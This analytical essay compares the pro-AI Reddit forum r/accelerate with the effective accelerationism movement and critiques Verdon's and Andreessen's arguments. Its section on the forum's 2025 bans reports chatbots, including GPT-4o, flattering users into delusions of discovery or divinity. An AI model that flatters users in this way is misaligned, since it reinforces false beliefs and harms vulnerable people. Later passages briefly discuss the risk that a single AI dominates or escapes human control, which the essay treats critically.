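# r/accelerate and effective accelerationism: what the pro-AI Reddit community shares with e/acc, and what it shows about opposition to AI safety

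## What r/accelerate is and whom it excludes

r/accelerate is a discussion forum on Reddit for people who want artificial intelligence developed faster. Reddit consists of many such forums, called subreddits. Each has its own subject and a name that begins with "r/", and volunteer moderators set its rules and can ban users. Latin Times (2025) describes r/accelerate as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more skeptical tech forums" and names two of those forums, r/singularity and r/futurology.

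The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. People who expect it usually think it will be brought about by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. To be "pro-singularity" is to look forward to that point and want it sooner. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Much of this work is based on a less optimistic view of superintelligence and the singularity. Some people who work on AI safety want AI development to slow down, and others would rather build the safeguards while development continues.

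Enthusiasts have two insults for their opponents. A "decel", short for decelerationist, wants to slow technology down. A "doomer" thinks advanced AI may well cause catastrophe. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a hostile opinion piece, describes both as labels for dismissing anyone who questions the case for speed. People often use the terms interchangeably, but wanting to slow technology down is different from expecting catastrophe. Someone who wants fewer data centers because of electricity prices is a decel but may have no opinion about extinction. An engineer who fears catastrophe but keeps building AI is a doomer and not a decel.

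Techdirt criticizes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and advocates developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. The subreddit's name resembles the movement's, but this is weak evidence of a connection, since "accelerate" is also the ordinary word for what its members want. Latin Times calls the subreddit pro-AI and pro-singularity and does not mention e/acc. In *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objects to counting everyone who is optimistic about AI as e/acc, because the movement has a manifesto with much stranger commitments.

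r/accelerate set itself apart from older forums, including r/singularity and r/Futurology. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) lists r/singularity as created on 28 January 2008 and r/Futurology on 12 December 2011. The Hive Index's directory entry, *About r/singularity*, gives that forum roughly 4.0 million members, about 240,000 of whom joined in the past year.

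*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflict over AI on Reddit, sorts forums into "polarized" communities, which exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and "general" ones, where people discuss AI broadly. It classes r/singularity as general, along with r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. This fits the reason Latin Times gives for the split, that r/singularity was too sceptical for enthusiasts, but doesn't confirm it, because a general forum contains sceptics but isn't necessarily sceptical overall. Either way, anyone who wanted to talk only to fellow enthusiasts would have had to go elsewhere.

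### Rules about conduct and rules about opinion

On a subreddit, users submit posts and comment on them. Moderators can remove posts and comments and ban users from that subreddit, but a banned user keeps the Reddit account and can post in other subreddits. Moderation relies on volunteers, reports from users, and Automod, a program that usually looks for particular words, phrases or patterns (Horne 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit's own rules override the moderators' rules. When the company updated its hate speech policies in June 2020, it closed an entire subreddit, r/The_Donald (Vanian 2020, *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*). Within those rules, moderators have a lot of freedom over whom they let in.

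Most rules that subreddit moderators write concern conduct (no insults, no spam) or subject matter, and rules about AI are usually the second kind. In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, the largest programming forum on Reddit, began a trial ban of two to four weeks on all posts about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content* describes the ban as an attempt to keep only high-quality discussion of AI. The moderators of r/opensource have gone further and barred AI projects. According to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, other rules they added also shut out people who maintain projects alone and people who don't speak English. *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of subreddit policies on AI-generated content, compared 99,969 subreddits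 that had rules and found that those with a rule on AI were more likely to be about art or celebrities, which is about what one would expect if moderators were mainly worried about AI-generated images.

Some of these rules are harsh, but none of them depends on what a user thinks of AI. r/programming's ban applied to posts about language models whether they praised or attacked them.

A rule against a viewpoint, unlike a rule of conduct, excludes posts for their conclusions. If a post that the moderators removed would have stayed up with the opposite conclusion but the same tone, length and subject, the rule was about opinion. For example, a courteous, well-sourced argument for a two-year pause in AI development breaks no ordinary rule of conduct and is on topic in a forum about the speed of AI development, so only a viewpoint rule would remove it.

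The ban on decels that people attribute to r/accelerate would be a rule of this kind, if it does what the name suggests. It is very poorly documented. Latin Times does not mention it, and there is no reliable published text of the rule, no date for it and no count of the users it has removed. Without the wording, we can't tell whom it covers. Moderators might ban anyone who argues for slowing down, or only people who turn up to jeer, which would make it closer to a rule about conduct. It is also unclear how they would treat someone who wants AI built quickly but tested for dangerous behaviour first, since that person belongs to AI safety by the usual definition but is hardly a decel.

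Rules about opinion are also hard to enforce automatically. Automod can find the phrase "pause AI" but can't distinguish a user who wants a pause from one who is mocking the idea, so moderators would have to read the posts themselves to enforce a rule like this. A new Reddit tool that Horne describes, Rules Hub, may change that. It uses language models to check whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, and moderators choose whether it flags suspect posts or removes them. Reddit had tried it in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year. It is not public whether r/accelerate was one of those communities.

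A one-sided forum can be reasonable. People who already agree on a premise can discuss what follows from it without defending it under every post, and those who disagree can go elsewhere, such as r/aiwars, which Zhang and colleagues class as mixed. But if moderators remove one side of an argument, the remaining posts reflect what the moderators allow as well as what the members think, and a reader can't separate the two. We could therefore learn very little from near-unanimity on r/accelerate about how many of its members have doubts.

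### The 2025 bans over AI delusions

The best-documented thing r/accelerate has ever done is to ban some of AI's most fervent admirers.

In May 2025, stories began to spread about people who had developed strange beliefs in long conversations with chatbots. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* retold a Rolling Stone report in which Reddit users described partners and relatives who thought a sentient AI had chosen them for a sacred mission. By early June, 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* had reported an announcement by r/accelerate's moderators that they had been quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god, or become one. A moderator put the number banned for this reason at "over 100" and wrote of an "uptick" that month.

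In the announcement, the moderator called these users "schizoposters", a forum insult rather than a diagnosis, but put most of the blame on chatbots. He or she described today's language models as "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery) that make unstable and narcissistic personalities worse, and added that AI was "rizzing them up", or charming them, "in a very unhealthy way at the moment".

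Latin Times adds some detail about what the users had been posting. Many insisted that they had unlocked "spiritual truths" or developed "recursive AI". The forum's nickname for them was "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper, which no reviewer had checked, about feedback loops in AI. (Howlround is the shriek a loudspeaker makes when a microphone picks up its own output.)

The nickname fairly describes the suspected mechanism. A user shares an idea and the chatbot praises it. The user comes back with a bolder version, and the chatbot treats that as the new starting point and praises it too, without ever disagreeing. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had admitted to a bad case of it in its model GPT-4o. In a statement that Latin Times quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback"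 from users, so the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Clinical writing gives the moderators' complaint some support. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Hamilton Morrin points out that people have long had delusions about new technology, including radios and satellites. Morrin thinks chatbots differ because they answer and reinforce what the user believes, however outlandish. *You’re Not Crazy*, a case report, describes a patient whose chat logs contained this sort of encouragement. The patient had also been taking prescription stimulants and had recently gone short of sleep, so the psychosis can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. It cleared up with treatment but returned three months later, after the patient had stopped the antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and continued using the chatbot heavily. One case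 with so many things changing together shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether any particular user of r/accelerate was ill, and the moderators had only posts to judge by.

The figure of 100 banned users is the moderators' own count, and the period it covers is unclear. Latin Times says the bans happened "in recent weeks", but 404 Media says the moderators had "already" banned that many and dates only the rise to the current month, so the total may have built up over a longer time. The figure is also given without the forum's total membership, so it doesn't show what share of users were banned.

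Even so, the episode suggests that r/accelerate excludes more than decels. People who believe they have built a god out of ChatGPT are not asking for AI to slow down, so the moderators evidently wanted more from members than enthusiasm. They may have wanted some contact with reality, or only posts that other people would want to read. Latin Times suggests they saw the posts as a threat to the integrity of their space, which is its reporter's interpretation and a plausible one.

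The moderators were also publicly criticising AI products, in strong terms, for a fault that harms users. People in AI safety make the same complaint about sycophancy, but this is not evidence of much wider agreement. Someone can think that current chatbots flatter people dangerously and still want better ones as soon as possible, and the phrase "at the moment" in the announcement suggests that its writer expected the problem to pass. In both news reports the moderators' remedy is to ban the users, and neither report describes them as asking for regulation or a slower release of new models. Still, whoever wrote the announcement believed that AI could do harm.

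### Gaps in the record

The 2025 reports quote moderators but contain almost no information about other members. No survey has covered who they are, what they do for a living, how soon they expect superintelligence, or how many would call themselves e/acc. No one has published a reliable founding date or membership figure either, though the reporting shows that the forum existed by the spring of 2025.

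Academic studies of Reddit have overlooked r/accelerate. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected posts from 39 subreddits to study trust in AI, but r/accelerate was not one of them. Zhang and colleagues gathered 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, chosen from 74 candidates that did not include r/accelerate. Their search method may explain why. To find polarized forums, they used 17 queries, including "AI art theft", "poison AI" and "tarpit" (a trap for the programs that collect training data), and then followed links and cross-posts. Such queries lead to disputes over AI art and data scraping, where people argue far more about copying than about the speed of AI development. Among the study's four pro-AI forums, r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94.3% of the posts analyzed. The findings about "pro-AI communities" are therefore mostly about people who defend AI pictures, and it is unclear how well they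 apply to people who are waiting for the singularity.

The gaps will be hard to fill later. In August 2025 Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, relayed a report from The Verge that Reddit would stop the Internet Archive from saving post pages, comments and user profiles, leaving it only the site's front page. In September 2026 Reddit announced that it would also close its public API, which outside software uses to read the site, that November. If r/accelerate's moderators have rewritten their rules since 2025, outsiders may have no independent copy of the earlier version.

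## The case for acceleration made by Verdon and Andreessen

E/acc is much better documented than r/accelerate because its founders wrote their doctrine down. In May 2022, four Twitter users known as Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle published a newsletter announcing it. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the first reactions mixed approval, criticism and puzzlement, and several people asked what e/acc was.

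The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause human extinction. "Accelerationism" comes from an older body of theory associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society. E/acc's founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Others in that tradition rejected e/acc. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls it "rubbish" and a rebranding of market optimism for the age of AI.

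Few people knew who was behind the Beff Jezos account until Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Verdon is a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, an AI hardware startup. The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him at length in July 2026 in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Verdon described Jezos as an "instrumental character". He said he had noticed that Twitter drove every debate to two extremes, so he took the one furthest from AI safety, whatever his own view. His longer writings and interviews are therefore a better guide to what he believes than his posts.

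### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) is the fullest early statement of the doctrine. It begins with the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. Free energy, $F = U - TS$, is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Here $U$ is the total energy, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. A living thing takes in free energy as food or sunlight, uses it to stay alive, and gives off heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings. England's theory of "dissipative adaptation" holds that matter driven by outside energy tends towards arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it.

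The founders trace this to a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{backward})} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the entropy the process produces and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If $\Delta S$ is only ten times $k$, the process is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards.

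The rest of the *Notes* builds on England's principle. It treats evolution as a special case, because organisms that copy themselves burn more free energy. In this account, intelligence helps organisms find resources, and companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism gives resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation, so the founders call capitalism intelligent. They want to follow what they call the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract more free energy.

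Talking to Hsu, Verdon measured progress by the Kardashev scale, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II uses its star's output, and a Type III its galaxy's. In Carl Sagan's version, each step is a ten-billion-fold increase, and humanity is at about 0.7. Verdon thinks humanity needs AI to climb further, because problems such as nuclear fusion and settling Mars require more intelligence than people have.

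The physics is weaker than it looks. The theorem compares a process with its own reversal, but the founders use it to compare futures, and write that the universe "exponentially favors" those in which matter captures more free energy. To compare two futures, we also need to know how easily the system can reach each of them. Dry firewood would produce entropy by burning, but it can sit unburned in a shed for fifty years. Dissipating energy also doesn't require intelligence, as forest fires show. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the idea that one simple thermodynamic principle favours ever more complex and intelligent life as "memetically sticky". The founders' argument switches terms partway through. In the early steps of the *Notes*, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the time the founders state their goal, civilisations are converting it into "utility",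 which does not appear in the theorem.

Even if the physics were right, it would describe what tends to happen, and we'd still need a reason to help it along. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes*, using the example of a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

Verdon's main answer is "accelerate or die". He told Hsu that people and societies that embrace technology will gain wealth, influence and descendants, and that the others will fade out. This is an appeal to self-interest, so it only works on people who expect to be among the survivors. Verdon also says that a species loses fitness if it stands still but stops resembling what it was if it changes fast, and he expects some future machines to be "completely unanchored from humans". The *Notes* profess no particular allegiance to biological life. This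 offers very little to anyone worried that machines will replace people, since acceleration might be how that happens. Verdon says that nobody can stop progress, but that we can still avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". Earlier in the same interview, though, he had dismissed reducing suffering as a goal because suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, which is also true of goodness.

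His second answer is that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, so we should measure persistence directly. He compares critics who find this inhuman to the people who shouted at Galileo. But astronomers could check Galileo's claims with a telescope, and no instrument could show that capturing energy matters more than being happy. Pain may well have evolved as a warning, but someone with chronic pain that poses no danger still has good reason to want it gone.

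It is also unclear what Verdon wants to maximise. At different points in the interview it is free energy, persistence, and the total intelligence of civilisation, which he gets by multiplying its power use by its intelligence per watt and calls "the ultimate good". These can conflict. A human brain runs on 20 watts, he points out, while Anthropic's model Mythos needs, at his loose guess, a megawatt. By energy use the model is 50,000 times as good as the brain, and by intelligence per watt the brain may be far ahead. (Extropic's business is raising intelligence per watt.)

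The founders' argument about consciousness is also weak. They dismiss the fear of "zombie" intelligences, clever machines that experience nothing, because they believe conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on LessWrong, identifies this claim as a central crux. The founders offer no evidence for it, and if they are wrong, a galaxy of machines that feel nothing would still rank high on the Kardashev scale.

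### Many AIs or one

Finally, the founders argue that many competing AIs are safer than central control. The *Notes* cite Ronald Fisher's theorem in genetics, that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In their view, regulators reduce variance and so slow adaptation. They also think that planners work from crude models of a chaotic world, and that anyone who corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls everything below it.

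Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because the stronger side could predict and dominate the weaker one. He wants open-source models and a right to own AI computing power, described as a "Second Amendment for AI" in the headline of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected in July 2026 that one AI could come to dominate the others. Nothing in Fisher's theorem prevents this, since selection uses up the variance it depends on. If two AI developers start with equal computing power, and one doubles it every year while the other quadruples it, after ten years the faster one has 1,024 times as much as its rival, or 99.9% of the total, and almost no variance remains. In nature, mutation and separate habitats keep renewing variance. Whether anything would do the same for AI depends on technology, business and law.

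The interview contains two replies to this kind of worry. The first is that any central system, however clever, can take in only a limited amount of information. That is a good argument against a planner who runs an economy from one office, but a dominant developer could run millions of copies of its model, each observing local conditions. The second is that people who expected an AI to improve itself overnight ignored the thermodynamic limits on computing. Such limits exist, but Verdon also talks of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from new hardware, so by his own account they are a long way off. He could fairly answer that new hardware takes years to build, which gives rivals time to catch up.

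Verdon thinks that Anthropic is close to building a single dominant AI, and he urges people to join rival labs and contribute to open source to prevent it. So he doesn't believe that physics rules out such an AI. Competition among many AIs is then a policy that people have to choose and work for.

Hsu suggested a more moderate position to Verdon, which was to keep as much variance as possible but cut the risk of an outcome that is terrible for humans. Verdon replied that cutting this risk would also cut breakthroughs, because both come from the extremes. He is mostly right about startups. A failed company costs its investors their money and everyone else carries on, just as a failed mutation kills one organism and spares the species. The analogy breaks down if an AI could kill everyone or take permanent control, because nobody could then carry on as before. His argument therefore depends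 heavily on how much damage a single failure could do.

Verdon answers that fear with "hyperstition", his word for beliefs that help make themselves true. He says people who dwell on doom steer towards it, and he points out that worries about AI helped give rise to Anthropic. He has a point about Anthropic, but thinking about a danger can also help prevent it, as it does when people write fire codes.

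He is more persuasive on the dangers of control. He and Hsu argue that stopping AI development everywhere would require someone to police every computer on Earth, and that such power would attract people who want to abuse it. Anyone who favours a worldwide halt needs an answer to this argument, but it is a political one and does not depend on dissipative adaptation.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen uses economic arguments to reach a similar conclusion. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that nobody should hold it back.

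Andreessen argues that everything good follows from economic growth, and that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he says, only technology can keep growth going. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that markets are the best way to produce it because prices carry knowledge that no central planner could gather. He also cites William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society.

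Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He expects it to find cures and to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that causing deaths this way is "a form of murder".

Andreessen is right that a cure that arrives late has victims, and people overlook them because nobody knows their names. But he counts only the lives that AI would save. If AI also has some chance of killing a great many people, slowing down might save lives on balance, depending on how large that chance is and how much a delay would reduce it. He estimates neither. As for the charge of murder, hardly anyone accuses a regulator of it for holding back a new drug for testing, even though some patients die whom the drug would have saved.

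Andreessen rejects universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because it would turn people into "zoo animals". He expects there to be enough work instead. He follows Milton Friedman in holding that human wants are infinite, and concludes that demand is infinite too and job growth "can continue forever". But endless demand for goods need not create endless demand for human labour if machines can make the goods more cheaply. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. This implies that people would have something to sell, but not that they would earn enough to cover their rent. His best reply is that he expects technology to push prices towards zero as well, so that even a low wage would buy a lot, though this would have to include housing.

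Andreessen then lists his enemies. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades, under names that include "existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects), "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but then describes the people who hold those ideas as bitter and enraged. He doesn't answer any of the arguments for taking existential risk from AI seriously. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list. The columnist Ezra Klein, whom Fortune quotes as a critic of e/acc, thought so much contempt for society would turn people against growth.

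Andreessen also denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) argues that it is both in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. This seems fair, since Andreessen names socialism as an enemy in the manifesto and hopes for a population of 50 billion.

Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on England's theory. He does borrow from e/acc's circle. Jezos and bayeslord are the first two names on his list of "patron saints", Land is further down, and he praises variance and evolution much as Verdon does. But he uses evolution as an analogy for how markets select ideas, and he treats human welfare as the purpose of the whole process. "All the machines work for us", he writes. Someone could accept his entire economic case and still think that a future without people would be a disaster.

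### E/acc's standing since 2023

In 2023 e/acc was fashionable in Silicon Valley, and investors including Andreessen and Garry Tan added it to their social media profiles. Critics doubted that the philosophy mattered much. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. This is plausible for investors, who already had reasons to want fewer rules before e/acc gave them a thermodynamic argument.

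Donald Trump's election in November 2024 raised hopes of deregulation among technology executives, and Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism. Some of those hopes were disappointed, judging by the 404 Media headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

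In the 2026 interview, Verdon said "we won", then immediately added "at least for now". He meant that e/acc had offset the influence of AI safety and helped to prevent heavy regulation. He approved of most of the Trump administration's AI policy but thought the trend might be reversing. It is hard to say how much credit e/acc deserves, because AI companies and their investors would have wanted light regulation anyway.

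His position has softened a little. He told Hsu's co-interviewer that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important, with only a few simple decisions made at the top, such as a central bank setting one interest rate. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI", he said, though he liked none of the current proposals and preferred to have no regulation for now.

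## What r/accelerate shares with e/acc and where they differ

The subreddit and the movement share the word "accelerate", which comes from radical theory, some of it left-wing. Srnicek and Williams's *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, from the early 2010s, opens with climate breakdown and other crises that, in their view, make a mockery of existing politics. Gordon (2021), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, discusses it among manifestos that place themselves in the Marxist tradition. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe accelerationism in general as the idea that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and technology is through them. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, early accelerationist camps on Twitter went by "left/acc", "right/acc"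 and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"), so the founders of e/acc were adding another camp to an existing set.

E/acc applies the word "accelerate" to technology, above all AI. On r/accelerate, the word is documented only as the forum's name, which could come from Srnicek and Williams, or simply from the everyday meaning of the word, as easily as from Verdon.

### Which words came from e/acc

"Decel" is the shared term most closely tied to e/acc. In October 2023 Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith, introduced it as derogatory slang used by "the e/acc community". A month later a TechCrunch headline, which *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists among its references, used "effective accelerationism", "doomers" and "decels" together. If r/accelerate bans people as "decels", the word is probably the best sign of e/acc's influence on the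 forum. But Latin Times doesn't use the word, and nobody has published a count of how often members do. Members could also have picked it up second-hand, since by late 2023 it was appearing in blogs and headlines well outside the movement.

"Doomer" is harder to trace because many people outside e/acc also use it. The Atlantic ran the headline "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" in June 2023, months before Smith had to explain "decel" to his readers. The use of "doomer" on r/accelerate is undocumented.

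The term "singularity" is much older than e/acc. Carrigan (2018), in *Accelerating into the singularity*, quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who borrows it from physics. At the centre of a black hole, mathematics and our ability to understand what happens both break down. By analogy, a singularity in history would be a change so dramatic that "human affairs as we understand them today came to an end". Reddit had a forum for the idea from 2008. r/Futurology was two years old when its moderator announced, around eight years before e/acc began, that it would become one of the site's default subreddits. Alfonso, in *Meet Reddit's newest 'front page' community, r/futurology*, expected this to bring a flurry of new users.

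Apart from the name, "singularity" is the only word on the list that reporting connects with r/accelerate, which Latin Times calls "pro-singularity". The word may even mark a difference between the forum and Verdon. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) breaks the concept into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Verdon wants acceleration and far more intelligence, but he doubts the discontinuity, at least in its overnight form, because he thinks computing runs into physical limits. He sees progress up the Kardashev scale as long and continuous.

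Hopes for a post-scarcity society, in which machines make goods so cheaply that people need not work to live well, go back even further. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned, in a passage O'Neill and colleagues quote, that solving the problem of scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* is a left-wing version of the same hope and, Gordon notes, relies heavily on a passage about machines in Marx's notebooks. Know Your Meme, a fan encyclopedia, describes e/acc as the belief that AI will lead to a "post-scarcity technological utopia". That description doesn't fit Verdon's own writing very well, though it may fit many people who put e/acc in their profiles. No reporting shows how r/accelerate's members use the term, or whether they use it much.

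The two groups probably share a good deal of vocabulary, but this doesn't show that one came from the other, because both could have independently wanted AI sooner and called it "acceleration". Stronger evidence would be early posts on r/accelerate that repeated ideas peculiar to e/acc, such as the "will of the universe" or the claim that thermodynamics favours intelligence. A founding announcement that linked to e/acc's newsletter, or moderators who had been active in the movement, would be better still.

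Even unusual jargon can mislead as a sign of what someone has read, because chatbots now spread it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. The topics included hyperstition, Verdon's word for self-fulfilling beliefs, and the paper traces the model's imagery partly to social media posts from little-known online communities. A user of r/accelerate could in principle learn accelerationist terms from a chatbot without reading an accelerationist.

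Counting words wouldn't show how much e/acc is in r/accelerate's posts either, so someone would have to read them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether terms such as "AI bro" and "luddite" could pick out posts about the AI conflict, using 382 posts from forums devoted to it. The strict version of the method kept only 113 of them (29.6%), because users often expressed their views through memes, images and context.

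Reading them might still show only that the members and Verdon start from the same assumptions. Brennan makes this point about Silicon Valley in general in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Andreessen wants AI as soon as possible, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. Both think the future will get very strange very quickly and that AI will largely determine it. Believing that superintelligence is coming is therefore not enough to make someone e/acc, since Yudkowsky believes it too.

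### The dispute over "decel"

Techdirt argues that the label "decel" makes doubt "morally suspect" and presents caution as weakness. This is a fair complaint, because people can use the word to dismiss a concern without answering it. Techdirt also calls the practice "epistemic authoritarianism" and e/acc itself fascist, which is much harder to defend. An insult on X doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and a moderator who bans "decels" has some power over them, but only in one forum.

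Calling someone a "decel" also implies that people disagree only about speed. TodePond objects to the label in *e/acc towards what?* because the blogger wants progress to be ten times faster, but towards something else. "Luddite" is misleading in the same way. Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) reports that the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg called the prediction that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea". A reader of the Techdirt piece pointed out that the original Luddites attacked machines as a convenient target and weren't necessarily against machinery itself. They were protesting hardship and inequality.

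Smith makes the best case for using the word "decel". He admits that most decels wouldn't recognise themselves in it, but he defines them by the effect of their attitudes, which "end up working in that direction". His main example is the campaign against the mRNA vaccines for Covid. He cites figures showing that a third of Republicans had not had the vaccine, and that 57% of those who had been vaccinated now regretted it. He expects the campaign to spread to mRNA vaccines against cancer and malaria. He also includes the online movement against solar power, and suggests that the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s achieved more than any other modern decels.

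Smith doesn't count every critic as a decel. He thinks people could reasonably question vaccine mandates, or the precedent set by rushing the vaccines through trials. He objects to people who keep fighting a technology after the evidence is in, and it is useful to have a word for them.

Smith's argument fits AI much less well than it fits vaccines. The vaccines had been through trials and millions of people had taken them, so he could point to the results. He offers no comparable evidence for AI. He says that the main fear is of losing jobs, and dismisses the fear of extinction as coming from "a few online 'rationalists'". A commenter replied that many computer scientists and engineers share that fear. The survey figures that O'Neill and colleagues cite support the commenter. About two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but 38%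 put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Those respondents may be wrong, but unlike opponents of the vaccines, they aren't disregarding trial results.

Another difficulty with judging people by their effect is that nobody knows the effect in advance. If a safety test delays a product by some months but prevents an accident that would have turned the public against AI, the people who demanded the test were accelerating AI without knowing it. A moderator who used Smith's definition to decide on bans would have to guess the effect of each argument.

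### Human lives or more intelligence

The deepest possible disagreement is over the purpose of acceleration. Verdon accepts machine successors to humanity, and might count them as progress if they were intelligent enough. Someone who hopes for post-scarcity wants people to live longer and work less. If machines replaced humanity and went on to capture the energy of a galaxy, Verdon's project would have succeeded, but none of that person's hopes would have been met.

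It is plausible that r/accelerate's members want AI progress for the sake of human beings, but this is undocumented. The closest evidence is the moderators' complaint in 2025 that chatbots were affecting users "in a very unhealthy way", which suggests that at least one moderator cared what AI does to people. We can't infer much from the community being "pro-singularity". Shanahan defines a singularity as a change that the economy, the law and the state would not survive in their present form, and a person might look forward to that for the sake of human beings or for the sake of whatever comes next. Brennan lists extropianism, the wish to settle space and to create or become "posthuman" minds, separately from the expectation of superintelligence, but one person can easily hold both beliefs.

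Not everyone in e/acc agrees with Verdon. Andreessen wants machines to work for people, and the "utopia" in Know Your Meme's description sounds like a place for humans. The divide may be between Verdon and most other enthusiasts, including many who call themselves e/acc, rather than between e/acc and r/accelerate.

Someone who wants AI to benefit people has a reason to care whether anyone can control it, because it has to keep serving people after it becomes more capable than they are. If control fails, that person has more to lose than someone who values intelligence wherever it occurs.

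### Wants, work and income

O'Neill and colleagues list the claim that human wants are infinite as one of the main arguments of effective accelerationism. Their list closely follows Andreessen's manifesto, so the claim is better attributed to him than to the whole movement.

Taken literally, it rules out post-scarcity. Economists call a good scarce when people want more of it than there is, so if wants have no limit, scarcity can't end. But most hopes for post-scarcity require only that everyone can live well without working, and people could have that while still wanting more.

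It is harder to explain how people without jobs would pay for things. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income and relies on falling prices. If prices fell by 99%, a household that spends $40,000 a year would need only $400 to buy the same things, but someone with no wage, savings or benefits still couldn't pay. So people who imagine a society without work usually also imagine income that doesn't depend on work, whether from regular state payments, a share in the machines, or common ownership, as in the communist version.

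Some of r/accelerate's members probably favour a basic income and so disagree with Andreessen about it, but this is a guess, since no survey or report covers their economic views. A forum for people who want AI sooner could include both libertarians and socialists. Supporting a basic income also doesn't imply enthusiasm for AI. O'Neill and colleagues, who severely criticise e/acc and would prefer tool-like systems to AI that acts on its own, recommend a basic income and a wealth tax in case AI causes mass unemployment.

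### A network and a forum

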